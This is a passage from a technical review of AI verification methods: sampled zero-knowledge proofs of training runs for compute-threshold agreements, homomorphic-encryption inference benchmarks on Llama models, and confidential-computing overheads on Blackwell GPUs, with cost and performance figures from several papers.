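The most computationally demanding challenge is called a "full-step" proof, but its budget covers only one microbatch of 2,048 tokens, the portion of a training step that the system processes at one time. A full step averages 156 million tokens (15.6 trillion tokens divided by 100,000 steps), or about 76,000 microbatches. A proof of the whole step would also have to show that the developer correctly added up the gradients from all of them, which the per-layer budget doesn't include. The developer could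 commit to the partial sums and let the auditor sample those too, which would probably keep the added computation manageable.

Proving a single microbatch takes 1,024 GPUs about seven hours. One H100 at its peak rate could do the microbatch's training computation in five seconds, so the proof uses about five million times as much GPU time, even though it checks only a sample of the outputs. The whole $326,000 pays for the equivalent of 23 such proofs, and the run has 7.6 billion microbatches.

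This can still catch widespread cheating. If 1 percent of the training steps departed from the specification in every operation, about 100 of the 10,000 small challenges would land on those steps. In their security analysis, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that the auditor checks 1,000 steps. The auditor would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing every bad step if 1 percent of steps were bad, but a 99 percent chance of missing a single bad step. At $14,000 each, 1,000 full-step proofs would cost $14 million, or 14 percent of the training budget.

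They argue that enforcing a compute threshold takes far fewer proofs, costing a total of $15,000 to $25,000, because the ways to hide extra computing leave obvious traces. A larger model doesn't match the shape of the committed weights, and extra training steps show up in the traffic record. If the developer trains on α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks all miss the difference with probability α^−Q. A 99 percent chance of detection therefore takes two checks if the developer used ten times the declared data, and 49 if it used 10 percent more.

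The proposal's list of ways to hide computing leaves one out. A developer could secretly train a model on another cluster and swap its weights into the declared run between two steps. All the other steps would be correct, so only a challenge to that one update would expose the swap. Checking 100 random weights at every step might solve this with little computing, because one Adam update takes only a few operations per weight. Under the same assumptions, these checks would probably take less than 100 GPU-hours over the whole run. The developer would also have to commit to the gradients and Adam's averages at every step.

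### Is the old estimate wrong?

According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of training at about 500,000 times. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reply that the impracticality is "paradigm-bound rather than fundamental" and that their proposal's overhead is about five orders of magnitude lower.

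Baker and colleagues' estimate is for proving training, while the 2 to 10 percent figure is for recording it so that an auditor can later ask for a few proofs. The new design has about ten times the overhead of the old estimate for each microbatch it covers, and its total overhead is lower almost entirely because it proves so little of the training.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are right that a regulator can detect large-scale cheating without a proof of every step, and the old estimate is a poor guide to the cost of doing so. But they haven't shown that proving every step is any closer to practical. Although inference provers that use integers now have overheads far below 500,000 times, a complete proof of this run would cost about $7 billion even at FlashProve's 72 times.

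Floating-point proofs that require less computation would help most with the larger samples needed to catch rare cheating. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point to recent work on a version of sumcheck that tolerates small rounding errors, and estimate that such a method could cut the main proving workload by a factor of 10 to 100. Training in 8-bit integers with exact sums would remove the rounding problem, but they know of no frontier model pre-trained entirely that way.

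### What the design does not yet cover

The design is for pre-training a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose this as the simplest case and list the other cases among 13 open problems.

The trillion-parameter example is a mixture-of-experts model, which the design doesn't cover yet. The main difficulty is that the router chooses the experts during the run, so the developer would also have to commit to those choices and prove that they follow from the router's scores. The traffic between servers depends on the choices too, which makes it harder to match against the hashes. The arithmetic is less of a difficulty. For one output of an expert layer, the prover would check 18,432 terms (2,048 for each of nine experts), compared with 53,248 for the corresponding output in Llama 3.1 405B.

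Reinforcement learning, which developers use after pre-training to improve reasoning and other behavior, complicates the proof further because the model generates its own training text, and a program or a second model scores it. The proof has to cover the generation, including its random choices, and the scoring. If a second model does the scoring, the auditor may also need proof of how the developer trained that model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and code, where answers can be checked with a fixed rule.

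Developers increasingly split a training run across several data centers, and different parties may control the links between them. The auditor would need a trustworthy record from every link and a way to reconcile the records when the links have different clocks and delays.

The most serious gap for the design's trust model is inside each server. The taps record only traffic between servers, so they miss the tensor-parallel exchanges among a server's own GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the GPUs' secure enclaves could hash this traffic, but say Nvidia's current version lacks both the interface and the speed to do so. Using the enclaves would also bring back the dependence on a chip vendor that the researchers set out to avoid.

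Hardware errors could cause false alarms. GPUs occasionally produce a wrong bit without warning, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. If one corrupted a challenged value, an honest developer would fail the check. A developer could also make a deliberate change and blame it on the hardware.

No proof about a declared training run can rule out a second, undeclared one. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers as a separate task and list whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence among the ways to do it.

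### The 36-month forecast

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by about mid-2029, but say this depends on coordinated progress. Two of the three problems they call critical are engineering tasks: making the backward pass through attention deterministic with less than 5 percent overhead, and matching the bytes on the network to the values in the model.

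They consider the third the riskiest. Nobody has proved the backward pass of a complete language model in native floating point. Their first target is a model with a million parameters, 405,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. If that fails, they would have to redesign the protocol.

A demonstration on a small dense model by 2029 seems realistic. Provers have improved quickly, as FlashProve's 5,700-fold gain over VerInf shows, and sampling makes the model's size matter less. A slow prover is also tolerable because the developer needs the proofs only after the fact.

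The network equipment may take longer. A 400-gigabit link carries 50 GB per second, but Nvidia's BlueField-3 network card can hash only about 10 GB per second with the function the design uses. Some newer cards should come closer, and programmable chips could exceed the required speed. However, nobody has yet built an open, verified tap that rival states would both trust. Matching the traffic to the model also requires either a stable format from Nvidia's communication library or a modified version of the library that somebody has to maintain.

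The system probably could not verify a typical frontier run by 2029. Such a run may well combine mixture of experts, reinforcement learning, tensor parallelism and several data centers, each of which needs an extension that nobody has built. The 36-month timeline also covers only a proof of concept, and an international agreement would need equipment that had survived years of attempts to defeat it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom verification chips would take even longer.

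Regulators could use the recording part of the proposal earlier, without the proofs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also uses network taps and random samples from committed records, but it proposes checking the samples by rerunning them on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as the second option "if and when they mature". A rerun takes about as much computing as the original step, instead of millions of times more, and it doesn't require a proof of the backward pass. But the developer has to let its weights and data onto a machine that the auditor also trusts, and both sides have to be sure that only the verdict gets out.

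## Llama-2-7B on encrypted prompts

An isolated machine protects data only if both sides trust it. Homomorphic encryption removes the need for that trust but takes far more computation. Several teams have timed models with 7 to 8 billion parameters under the CKKS encryption scheme, and their measurements show which steps take the most time.

### Packing, multiplying and rotating

The customer's computer first turns each token into its list of 4,096 numbers. It then packs the numbers into ciphertexts that each have 32,768 positions, called slots, so a 128-token prompt fills 16 ciphertexts.

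To encrypt the numbers, the computer multiplies them by a large scaling factor and encodes them as a polynomial with 65,536 integer coefficients. It then adds a mask that only the key holder can remove, plus a little random noise. The noise is necessary for security and stays in the result, so CKKS results are approximate.

The server can add or multiply ciphertexts slot by slot, and it can rotate them. A rotation shifts every value by the same number of places and moves those at the end back to the start. The server has to build the whole model from these three operations. Its weights don't need encrypting, so most of the multiplications combine a ciphertext with unencrypted numbers.

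Suppose four slots contain the activations (2, 1, 3, 4), and the server wants their sum weighted by (5, 0, 1, 2). One multiplication gives (10, 0, 3, 8). The server now has to add these four numbers, but it can't take them out of their slots one by one. So it rotates the list by two places to get (3, 8, 10, 0) and adds this to the original, which gives (13, 8, 13, 8). It then rotates that result by one place and adds again, which leaves the answer, 21, in every slot.

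Rotations are slow because moving the slots also changes which key decrypts the ciphertext. To return to the customer's key, the server uses a switching key, which is one key encrypted under the other. The server splits the ciphertext's large numbers into pieces and multiplies them by parts of the switching key, running number-theoretic transforms in the process. Multiplying two ciphertexts requires the same procedure. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the total size of the auxiliary keys for a machine-learning model at 10 to 50 GB.

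### Levels and bootstrapping

Each multiplication also multiplies the scaling factors, as with the fixed-point numbers in zkLLM. The server divides to restore the scale, and this shrinks the ciphertext's modulus, the very large number at which its arithmetic wraps around. A ciphertext can therefore go through only a limited number of multiplications in a row, called its levels. A larger modulus would allow more levels, but would weaken the encryption unless the polynomials became longer.

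When the levels run out, the server has to bootstrap. It runs an approximate version of the decryption formula on the ciphertext, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. This produces a new ciphertext that contains nearly the same numbers but has a large modulus again.

Bootstrapping also uses multiplications. With the parameters in *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), it uses 15 levels and leaves 13 for the model. Moving the numbers between the slots and the coefficients takes four levels in one direction and three in the other, and a polynomial that removes unwanted multiples of the old modulus takes the remaining eight.

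Yu and colleagues timed these operations on an A100. Operations at higher levels take longer because the numbers are larger.

| Operation | Level 4 | Level 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two ciphertexts | 0.012 ms | 0.035 ms |
| Multiplying a ciphertext by weights | 0.088 ms | 0.179 ms |
| Rotating | 0.235 ms | 0.608 ms |
| Multiplying two ciphertexts | 0.319 ms | 0.817 ms |
| Bootstrapping up to this level | 66.9 ms | 125.6 ms |

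At level 4, the weighted sum above takes one multiplication, two rotations and two additions, which together take 0.58 milliseconds. The rotations take 81 percent of that time. Bootstrapping the result to level 13 would take another 126 milliseconds, more than 200 times as long as the sum. On unencrypted data, the same sum takes four multiplications and three additions.

A real system fills all 32,768 slots, which makes the comparison less extreme. Even then, multiplying by weights at level 4 yields about 370 million products per second, roughly 1/420,000 of the A100's peak for ordinary 16-bit numbers. Designers of these systems therefore spend much of their effort arranging the numbers so that each operation does as much as possible.

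### Softmax without exponentials or division

Softmax and the activation functions need exponentials, divisions and square roots, none of which CKKS provides. The server replaces them with polynomials, which use only additions and multiplications. For the exponential, Lim and colleagues describe the approximation

eˣ ≈ (1 + x/128)^128

For x = −1 this gives 0.3664, close to the true value of 0.3679. The server can compute the 128th power by squaring seven times, which uses seven of the 13 levels. Division takes a series of corrections, each with two more multiplications in a row.

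*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Seoul National University and the encryption company CryptoLab, describes a way to process Llama-2-7B's attention scores in eight levels, instead of the 13 that an earlier version of the method took. The method divides each score by four and applies a polynomial of degree 15, which takes four levels. It then normalizes and squares the results twice, which undoes the division by four and takes four more levels.

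The normalizing factors are harder to compute and require a polynomial of degree 128. But each row of scores has only one factor, so the server can calculate the factors in a few nearly empty ciphertexts. It bootstraps only those ciphertexts, not the much larger set of scores.

### Outlier values

A polynomial approximates a function well only within a chosen range, and a wider range needs a higher degree. Approximation is difficult in large language models because a few of their activations are far larger than the rest. In Llama-2-7B, Park and colleagues found inputs to the normalization step as large as 2,244.

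Bootstrapping has a similar restriction, since it is accurate only for numbers between −1 and 1. The server can divide the numbers by the largest expected value beforehand and multiply by it afterwards, but the multiplication also magnifies the error. In a simulation, the model needed about 12 bits of precision to predict text as well as the 16-bit original. With values up to 2,244, bootstrapping would need about 23 bits of precision, which requires a much slower version of the procedure.

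Park and colleagues reduced the outliers in two ways, neither of which requires retraining:

- They put a few special tokens at the start of every prompt. The largest values appear when the model first meets such tokens, so the server can compute that part in advance, without encryption, and reuse it for every customer. This reduced the largest normalization input from 2,244 to 7.65.
- They multiplied the activations by a matrix that spreads a large value over many coordinates, for example turning (0, 0, 0, 8) into (4, −4, −4, 4). Matching changes to the weights cancel the effect, so the model's output stays the same. Together with the special tokens, this reduced the largest output of one feed-forward matrix from 311 to 1.9.

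The first change alone brings the precision needed in bootstrapping down to about 15 bits.

The expected ranges still come from test data, and an unusual prompt could exceed them. Slightly larger values only make bootstrapping less precise, but the polynomials can produce very large errors outside their range, so Park and colleagues gave the polynomials wider margins. The server can't detect these errors because it never sees the unencrypted values. Jayashankar and colleagues list robustness to adversarial and unusual inputs as future work.

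### Encrypting only the end of the prompt

Park and colleagues' main test used a 4,096-token prompt in which only the last 128 tokens were encrypted. They report that eight RTX 4090 gaming GPUs took 85 seconds to process the prompt and 33 seconds to generate each output token.

The server first processes the 3,968 public tokens without encryption and keeps their key-value cache unencrypted. It then processes the 128 encrypted tokens. The public tokens must come first because tokens can't affect the ones before them. If the private tokens came first, every token after them would depend on encrypted data, and the server would have to process the whole prompt under encryption.

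With this split, the weight layers process 32 times fewer encrypted tokens. Each attention head calculates about 524,000 encrypted scores, compared with 8.4 million if the whole prompt were encrypted and the server skipped comparisons with later tokens. For 97 percent of those 524,000 scores, one of the two tokens is public, so the server doesn't have to multiply two ciphertexts.

The calculation for the public tokens also uses so few levels that it needs almost no bootstrapping. Park and colleagues designed a matrix multiplication that takes one level instead of three. Two of these multiplications and the softmax together use ten levels. Their method also stores one copy of each public matrix and rearranges it when needed, because storing every arrangement in advance would take too much memory.

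Based on their timings, processing the prompt through all 32 layers with full encryption would take roughly 33 minutes instead of 85 seconds. One layer took 2.66 seconds, including 1.5 seconds for attention. Full encryption would involve 16 times as much work in attention and 32 times as much in the rest of the layer. The estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that multiplying two ciphertexts takes no longer than multiplying a ciphertext by known numbers.

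The saving requires showing the server 97 percent of the prompt. In slides by Park and colleagues for a talk with the same title, a customer discusses tea houses in Taipei in plain text and encrypts only the message that says where they will be and when. That is a reasonable use, but a hospital that wants a summary of a patient's history, or an auditor with secret test questions, would have much less to leave public.

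Park and colleagues estimated the 85 and 33 seconds by timing one layer and multiplying by 32, which leaves out everything outside the layers, including the choice of the next token. At 33 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take 4.6 hours. Going from four to eight GPUs cut the time per layer by 41 percent for the prompt but only 13 percent for an output token.

The later slides report much faster inference with 128 encrypted tokens on eight newer RTX 5090s, at 15 seconds to the first output token and 1 second for each token after that. A 500-token answer would take under nine minutes. The newer cards can't account for a 33-fold gain in generation speed, so most of it must come from software or different test conditions. The slides don't specify how much public text preceded the encrypted tokens or whether the team timed a complete run.

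### An encrypted cache for longer answers

Llama-3-8B generates its answer one token at a time, and each token's 4,096 numbers fill only an eighth of a ciphertext's slots. The server spends as much time on the empty slots as on the full ones.

Yu and colleagues' system, Cachemir, fills the ciphertext with eight interleaved copies of the token. A few rotations line up each copy with a different part of the weight matrix, so one multiplication does eight times as much useful work. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, Cachemir needs 52 rotations, compared with 375 for an earlier method that pads the ciphertext with zeros.

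Cachemir also keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in an encrypted cache. Each ciphertext of keys holds eight tokens, and the server adds each new key in the next free position. The server spreads the values over several ciphertexts in a layout that suits the next multiplication. Updating the cache takes almost no time, but storing 1,024 tokens takes about 17 GB, while unencrypted 16-bit keys and values of the same width would need about 0.5 GB. The encoded weights take up hundreds of gigabytes more.

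Yu and colleagues estimate that Llama-2-7B takes 1.61 minutes per output token on one A100, for an encrypted 64-token prompt and a total length of 512 tokens. They added up timings of the model's parts instead of timing a complete answer. Each layer takes about 3.0 seconds per output token, including 1.78 seconds of bootstrapping, 0.69 seconds of multiplying by weights and 0.38 seconds for that token's share of the work on the prompt. This share implies that processing the whole prompt takes about an hour and a half. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not the best one for prompts.

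Generating all 448 new tokens would take about 12 hours. Yu and colleagues estimate that, on a CPU, two earlier systems without a cache would take 49 and 67 times as long as Cachemir, which uses one.

Cachemir also bootstraps a ciphertext only when it has no levels left, and restores only as many levels as the following steps need. This reduced the time per layer by about 9 percent on the CPU.

### Encrypting the whole prompt

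Jayashankar and colleagues encrypted all 128 tokens of a prompt for Llama-3-8B. In December 2025, they reported 295 seconds to the first output token on eight H100 GPUs. The version they published in September 2026 takes 62 seconds on eight H100s, or 43 seconds on eight newer B200s.

Memory was a major obstacle. To avoid rotations, the server stores each weight many times in different arrangements, which would have required 112 TB for a model whose 16-bit weights take up 16 GB. Jayashankar and colleagues noticed that this repetition produces long runs of identical values after encoding. By storing each value once, they reduced the total to 982 GB, which fits in the main memory of a large server. The software copies each layer's weights to the GPUs just before it needs them.

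A second team got almost the same speed on similar hardware. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a 4.51-times speedup over an earlier method that took 1,652 seconds. That works out to about 366 seconds on one H100, compared with Jayashankar and colleagues' 370.

| System and model | Encrypted tokens | GPUs | Prompt | Each output token | How the time was obtained |
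|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Last 128 of 4,096 | 8 RTX 4090 | 85 s | 33 s | One layer × 32 |
| Park and colleagues' slides | 128 | 8 RTX 5090 | 15 s | 1 s | Not stated |
| Jayashankar and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | All 128 | 8 H100 | 62 s | Not supported | Full run |
| Fan and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | All 128 | 1 H100 | 366 s | Not given | All 32 layers |
| Yu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | All 64, then up to 512 | 1 A100 | Included | 97 s | Sum of parts |

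None of these systems generates a complete answer entirely on the server. Lim and colleagues write that to do this, a system would have to combine an encrypted cache with an encrypted choice of the next token and an encrypted lookup of that token's embedding. Until a system does that, the customer's computer can decrypt the scores, choose a token and send it back encrypted, but it has to stay connected for the whole answer.

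### A gap of four orders of magnitude

Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 20 systems that run language models of up to 8 billion parameters with CKKS. They found that encrypted runs take roughly 10,000 times as long as unencrypted ones, and they consider this slowdown the main barrier to practical use.

Jayashankar and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. Running their 128-token prompt unencrypted took 0.03 seconds on one H100, so the encrypted run took about 12,000 times as long. On an A100, the factor was about 14,000.

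The gap is wider against a busy commercial server that batches requests. An A100 running at half its peak rate would need 0.013 seconds for the weight layers of the same prompt, and the encrypted run took 42,000 times as long.

Encrypted prompts are harder to combine, because two customers' numbers can share a ciphertext only if the customers share a key. One customer with many prompts can still benefit from combining them. *Terrazzo* (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026) ran BERT-Base on 256 inputs at once, using a newer encryption scheme that supports matrix multiplication directly. It reports 7 seconds per input on one RTX 5090, so the whole batch took about half an hour.

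Only a fifth of the implementations in Al Badawi and colleagues' survey encrypt the whole prompt and run a standard model without retraining or replacing any part of it. Jayashankar and colleagues' run would meet both conditions, but Park and colleagues' 4,096-token test would not. A reported runtime can therefore be for an easier task than the one a customer expects.

The polynomials themselves seem to do little harm to the model's quality. With Yu and colleagues' approximations, Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 8.83, the same as the original model's. Al Badawi and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high for models from the smallest version of BERT up to Llama-3-8B.

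### How the cost grows with width, depth and context

The number of ciphertexts and operations gives a rough formula for the encrypted running time. With T encrypted tokens, a total context of C tokens, P parameters, L layers, H attention heads per layer and a width of D, it is

encrypted time ≈ a × P × T + b × L × T × D + c × L × H × T × C

where a, b and c depend on the hardware and the encryption settings. The first term covers the multiplications by weights. The second covers the activations, including most of their polynomials and bootstrapping, and the third covers the attention scores. In a mixture-of-experts model, P would include the experts that the router didn't choose, unless the system could hide the choice more cheaply.

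The formula assumes full ciphertexts. In practice, the server has to round up to a whole number of ciphertexts, so short inputs are inefficient. Park and colleagues' layer took 2.66 seconds for 128 encrypted tokens and 1.03 seconds for a single output token, which is 49 times as long per token.

The layers have the same structure and run one after another, so doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the runtime. Width affects the weights and the activations differently. Jayashankar and colleagues ran BERT-Base and Llama-3-8B with 128 tokens on the same GPUs. Llama-3-8B has about 73 times as many parameters, but it took only 8 to 10 times as long on a single GPU. The number of layers times the width grows 14-fold, from 12 × 768 to 32 × 4,096, which is much closer to the measured increase. The number of bootstraps rose from 997 to 5,890. At the speed they measured for one bootstrap on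 an H100, the 5,890 bootstraps would take up about a third of the Llama run.

Multiplying by the weights takes a larger share of the time in larger models. If Cachemir's model were twice as wide, an output token would still fit in one ciphertext, and bootstrapping would still take about 1.78 seconds per layer. But each layer would have four times as many weights, so multiplying by them would take about 2.8 seconds instead of 0.69. Each layer would then take about 5 seconds instead of 3, and multiplying by the weights would be the largest part of that time.

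Context length matters most when the whole prompt is encrypted. With 32 heads and 128 tokens, the attention scores in one layer fill 16 ciphertexts, as do the activations. With 128 encrypted tokens at the end of a 4,096-token prompt, the scores fill 512. If all 4,096 tokens were encrypted, the activations would fill 512 ciphertexts and the scores would fill 16,384, or about half that if the server skipped each token's scores for later tokens.

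*FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this quadratic growth by using a model based on Mamba-2, which passes information along in a fixed-size state instead of comparing all pairs of tokens. A 12-layer model took 77 minutes to process 2,048 encrypted tokens on one A100. However, the customer's computer must take part in the calculation, and Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the model to suit the approximations. A provider could not use this method for an existing Llama model.

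### Adding a proof that the server did the right work

Jayashankar et al. and Yu et al. both assume that the server follows the protocol and at most tries to learn the data, so neither system would detect a server that ran a smaller model instead.

A zero-knowledge proof would have to cover all the rotations and bootstraps. None of the Llama systems above includes one, but the provers described earlier allow a rough estimate. At the overheads of Sable (about 50 times) and FlashProve (about 72 times), proving the 370-second run on one H100 would take another 5 to 7 hours for a single output token, which is 600,000 to 900,000 times as long as the ordinary 0.03-second run.

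The true figure could well be higher. Sumcheck makes large matrix products cheap to prove, but much of the encrypted run consists of number-theoretic transforms, key switching and rounding, which create many intermediate values that the prover must account for. Jayashankar and colleagues' ciphertexts also use dozens of different primes, and a prover that works in one finite field would have to emulate arithmetic modulo the others. However, ciphertext arithmetic is already exact, so the prover wouldn't have to replace the served model with an integer version.

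*Batch, Pack, and Prove* (2026) aims to reduce the cost with more efficient proofs for CKKS. Other researchers have proposed lighter checks that avoid a full proof, but these need careful study. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) examines how such schemes can fail.

Running the same encrypted prompt on a second server would add about 370 seconds of GPU time instead of several hours, and that server would learn nothing about the prompt. Because the arithmetic is exact, two honest servers should return identical ciphertexts. As with unencrypted reruns, at least one of the two servers has to be honest.

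## Qwen 3.5 397B on confidential Blackwell GPUs

Llama-3-8B took about 12,000 times as long on encrypted prompts as on ordinary ones. A secure enclave can run a model 50 times larger with a slowdown of only a few percent, but the customer has to trust the chip vendors and accept some risk from people with physical access to the server.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives results on Blackwell GPUs for Qwen 3.5 397B, an open mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters per token. Other tests on Blackwell GPUs found performance losses from almost nothing to nearly 40 percent, depending mostly on the software and on how often data enters or leaves a GPU.

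### From the customer to the GPU

To form an enclave, a GPU needs a confidential virtual machine running on an Intel or AMD server processor. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the server's owner can't obtain. When the virtual machine starts, the NVIDIA driver inside it and the GPU agree on a shared secret and use it to derive keys for all later traffic between them.

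The virtual machine then has to check that the GPU is genuine. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the procedure on an H100:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a unique secret key into the GPU and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key. The first key signs a certificate for the second.
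3. A verifier program in the virtual machine follows the chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate is no longer valid.
4. The GPU signs a report with the second key. The report has 64 records with hashes of components such as firmware and settings.
5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that firmware and driver and compares them with the report. The GPU fails if any value doesn't match.

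The server processor signs a similar report about the virtual machine and the software it loaded. The customer, or a service the customer trusts, checks both reports before releasing secrets, such as a prompt or the key that decrypts the model's weights. This normally happens once, at startup, so it adds no time to individual requests.

The customer's computer now encrypts the prompt and sends it to the virtual machine, which decrypts it in protected memory. The GPU can't read that memory, so the CPU encrypts the data again with a key it shares with the GPU and puts it in a "bounce buffer" (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). The server's owner can read this buffer, but it holds only ciphertext. The GPU copies the ciphertext, decrypts it and checks a tag that would reveal any change. Both sides also count the messages, so nobody can replay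 an old one. The answer comes back the same way.

Gu and colleagues found that the owner can still see the status of certain commands and may be able to infer the size of some transfers from their timing.

### Fast matrix products, slow crossings

The GPU keeps the weights and activations in a protected region of its own memory. A firewall blocks access from outside, but the data there isn't encrypted, so the GPU has nothing to decrypt when it multiplies matrices. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, compared the two modes on a B300:

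| Test on one B300 | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices | 1,574 trillion operations/s | 1,570 trillion operations/s | 99.8% |
| 96,000 matrix products in a row | 7.03 s | 7.04 s | 99.9% |
| Accessing the GPU's own memory | 3,156 GB/s | 2,879 GB/s | 91% |
| Copying from CPU to GPU | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s | 20% |
| Copying from GPU to CPU | 57.4 GB/s | 12.1 GB/s | 21% |

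Copies are slow partly because the software uses only about one CPU core at a time to encrypt them for each GPU, as Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Using 16 threads instead of one cut the speed from 10.2 to 5.4 GB per second. Yin and Wang reached 34 GB per second by using several separate processes, each with its own secure channels.

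Small transfers are the least efficient. The speeds Khan and colleagues report imply that copying 4 KB takes about 31 microseconds and copying 64 KB about 35, so most of the time is a fixed delay. Commands have a similar delay, with one GPU operation taking 15.7 microseconds to start in confidential mode and 3.5 in ordinary mode.

Yin and Wang's measurements suggest that their figure of about 330 microseconds for the fixed delay of a copy isn't typical. Copies into memory the program had already set aside took 31 microseconds, the same as in the other study. The larger figure may include time spent waiting for other transfers.

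A delay of 12 microseconds per command matters because a language model may need nearly 200 commands to produce one token. Khan and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B with vLLM, the serving program that Anthropic used as the baseline for FlashProve. With eight requests at once, each step took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5, and 12-microsecond delays on 185 commands account for almost all of the difference.

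The usual remedy is a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the CPU can start with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 operations per step, confidential mode took 2.41 times as long as ordinary mode when the CPU started each operation separately, and 1.04 times as long when the whole step was in one graph.

### NVIDIA's results for Qwen 3.5 397B

NVIDIA ran the 8-bit version of Qwen 3.5 397B in a virtual machine on a B300 server, with confidential mode off and then on. Each request asked for a 1,024-token answer. The table shows the drop in throughput per GPU.

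| Requests at once | 1,024-token prompts | 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

NVIDIA advertises 98 percent of ordinary performance, but only two of the 14 loads reached that figure. The average loss was still small, at 3.9 percent.

NVIDIA doesn't say how many of the server's GPUs shared the model, a number that affects how much data they had to exchange. It also recorded the time to the first token but left it out of the results. The test software included recent changes to SGLang, another serving program, that reduce the delays confidential mode causes. A provider with an older version could lose much more performance.

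### Paired runs on one B200 server

Khan and colleagues at Confidential.ai tested several models on a server with eight B200s, the slightly older Blackwell GPU. Each pair of runs used the same GPUs, disks and model files and differed only in the GPU's confidential mode and the type of virtual machine. They restarted the server between runs because an earlier test had once left a GPU in a bad state, which made a 2 percent loss look like 16 percent.

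| Model | GPUs | Software | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ten combinations of prompt and answer length | 1 | Patched | Median 1.2%, at most 6.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 2,048-token answers | 4 | Patched | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 2,048-token answers | 8 | Patched | 2.8–3.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B, 256-token answers | 8 | Patched | 1.9–11.1% |

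The last row is a rough check on NVIDIA's results. With 32 requests at once and prompts of about 8,000 tokens, Khan and colleagues measured a loss of 8.3 percent, compared with NVIDIA's 1.0 percent. Khan and colleagues' tests used shorter answers and turned off two SGLang features that help hide delays, which probably explains much of the gap. At 32,000 tokens, their loss was 1.9 percent.

For MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters, the slowdown from confidential mode depended heavily on answer length. On eight GPUs with 1,024-token prompts, confidential mode reduced throughput by 14.4 percent for 256-token answers and 1.1 percent for 2,048-token answers. The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more tokens.

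Most of these results come from single runs, which vary by about two percentage points. For example, the same test with 2,048-token answers gave losses of 1.1 and 4.8 percent on different occasions. The figures of 1.5 and 2.8 to 3.6 percent in the table are more reliable because they compare medians of five runs in each mode.

### How much tuning recovers

The 34 to 39 percent loss for Qwen3-8B comes from an optimization that works badly in confidential mode. A serving program normally prepares the next step while it copies the latest tokens from the GPU to the CPU. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for the copy before it can prepare the next step, which leaves the GPU idle.

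Yin and Wang, who work at the confidential computing company Phala, found the same problem in vLLM. They ran Qwen3.6-27B on one B300 with 128 requests at once:

| Scheduling | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping steps (the default) | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s |
| One step at a time | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

Overlapping steps made the ordinary server faster but the confidential server slower. Turning overlap off takes a single setting and recovered 57 percent of the lost throughput. The confidential server was then still 9 percent slower than the best ordinary server, almost entirely because it no longer overlapped steps.

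Yin and Wang also wrote a patch of about 30 lines that moves the waiting to a separate thread. With 512 requests at once, it raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 in ordinary mode. The patch therefore recovered about half the gap and reached 92 percent of ordinary throughput, though they describe it as recovering up to 92 percent of the gap. They lost access to the B300 before they had time to repeat the test.

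A similar patch worked better in SGLang. With the other changes, it reduced the single-GPU loss that Khan and colleagues measured to around 1 percent for most loads. The software version can matter more than the GPU, so a customer comparing providers should ask which version each one runs.

Light loads can hide the slowdown from confidential computing. When Yin and Wang sent a 120-billion-parameter model about 1.2 requests per second, throughput fell by only 1.1 percent.

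### Loading and swapping models

Weights normally move from the CPU to the GPU once and then stay there. A provider that keeps switching models on the same GPU has to repeat this slow transfer while serving users.

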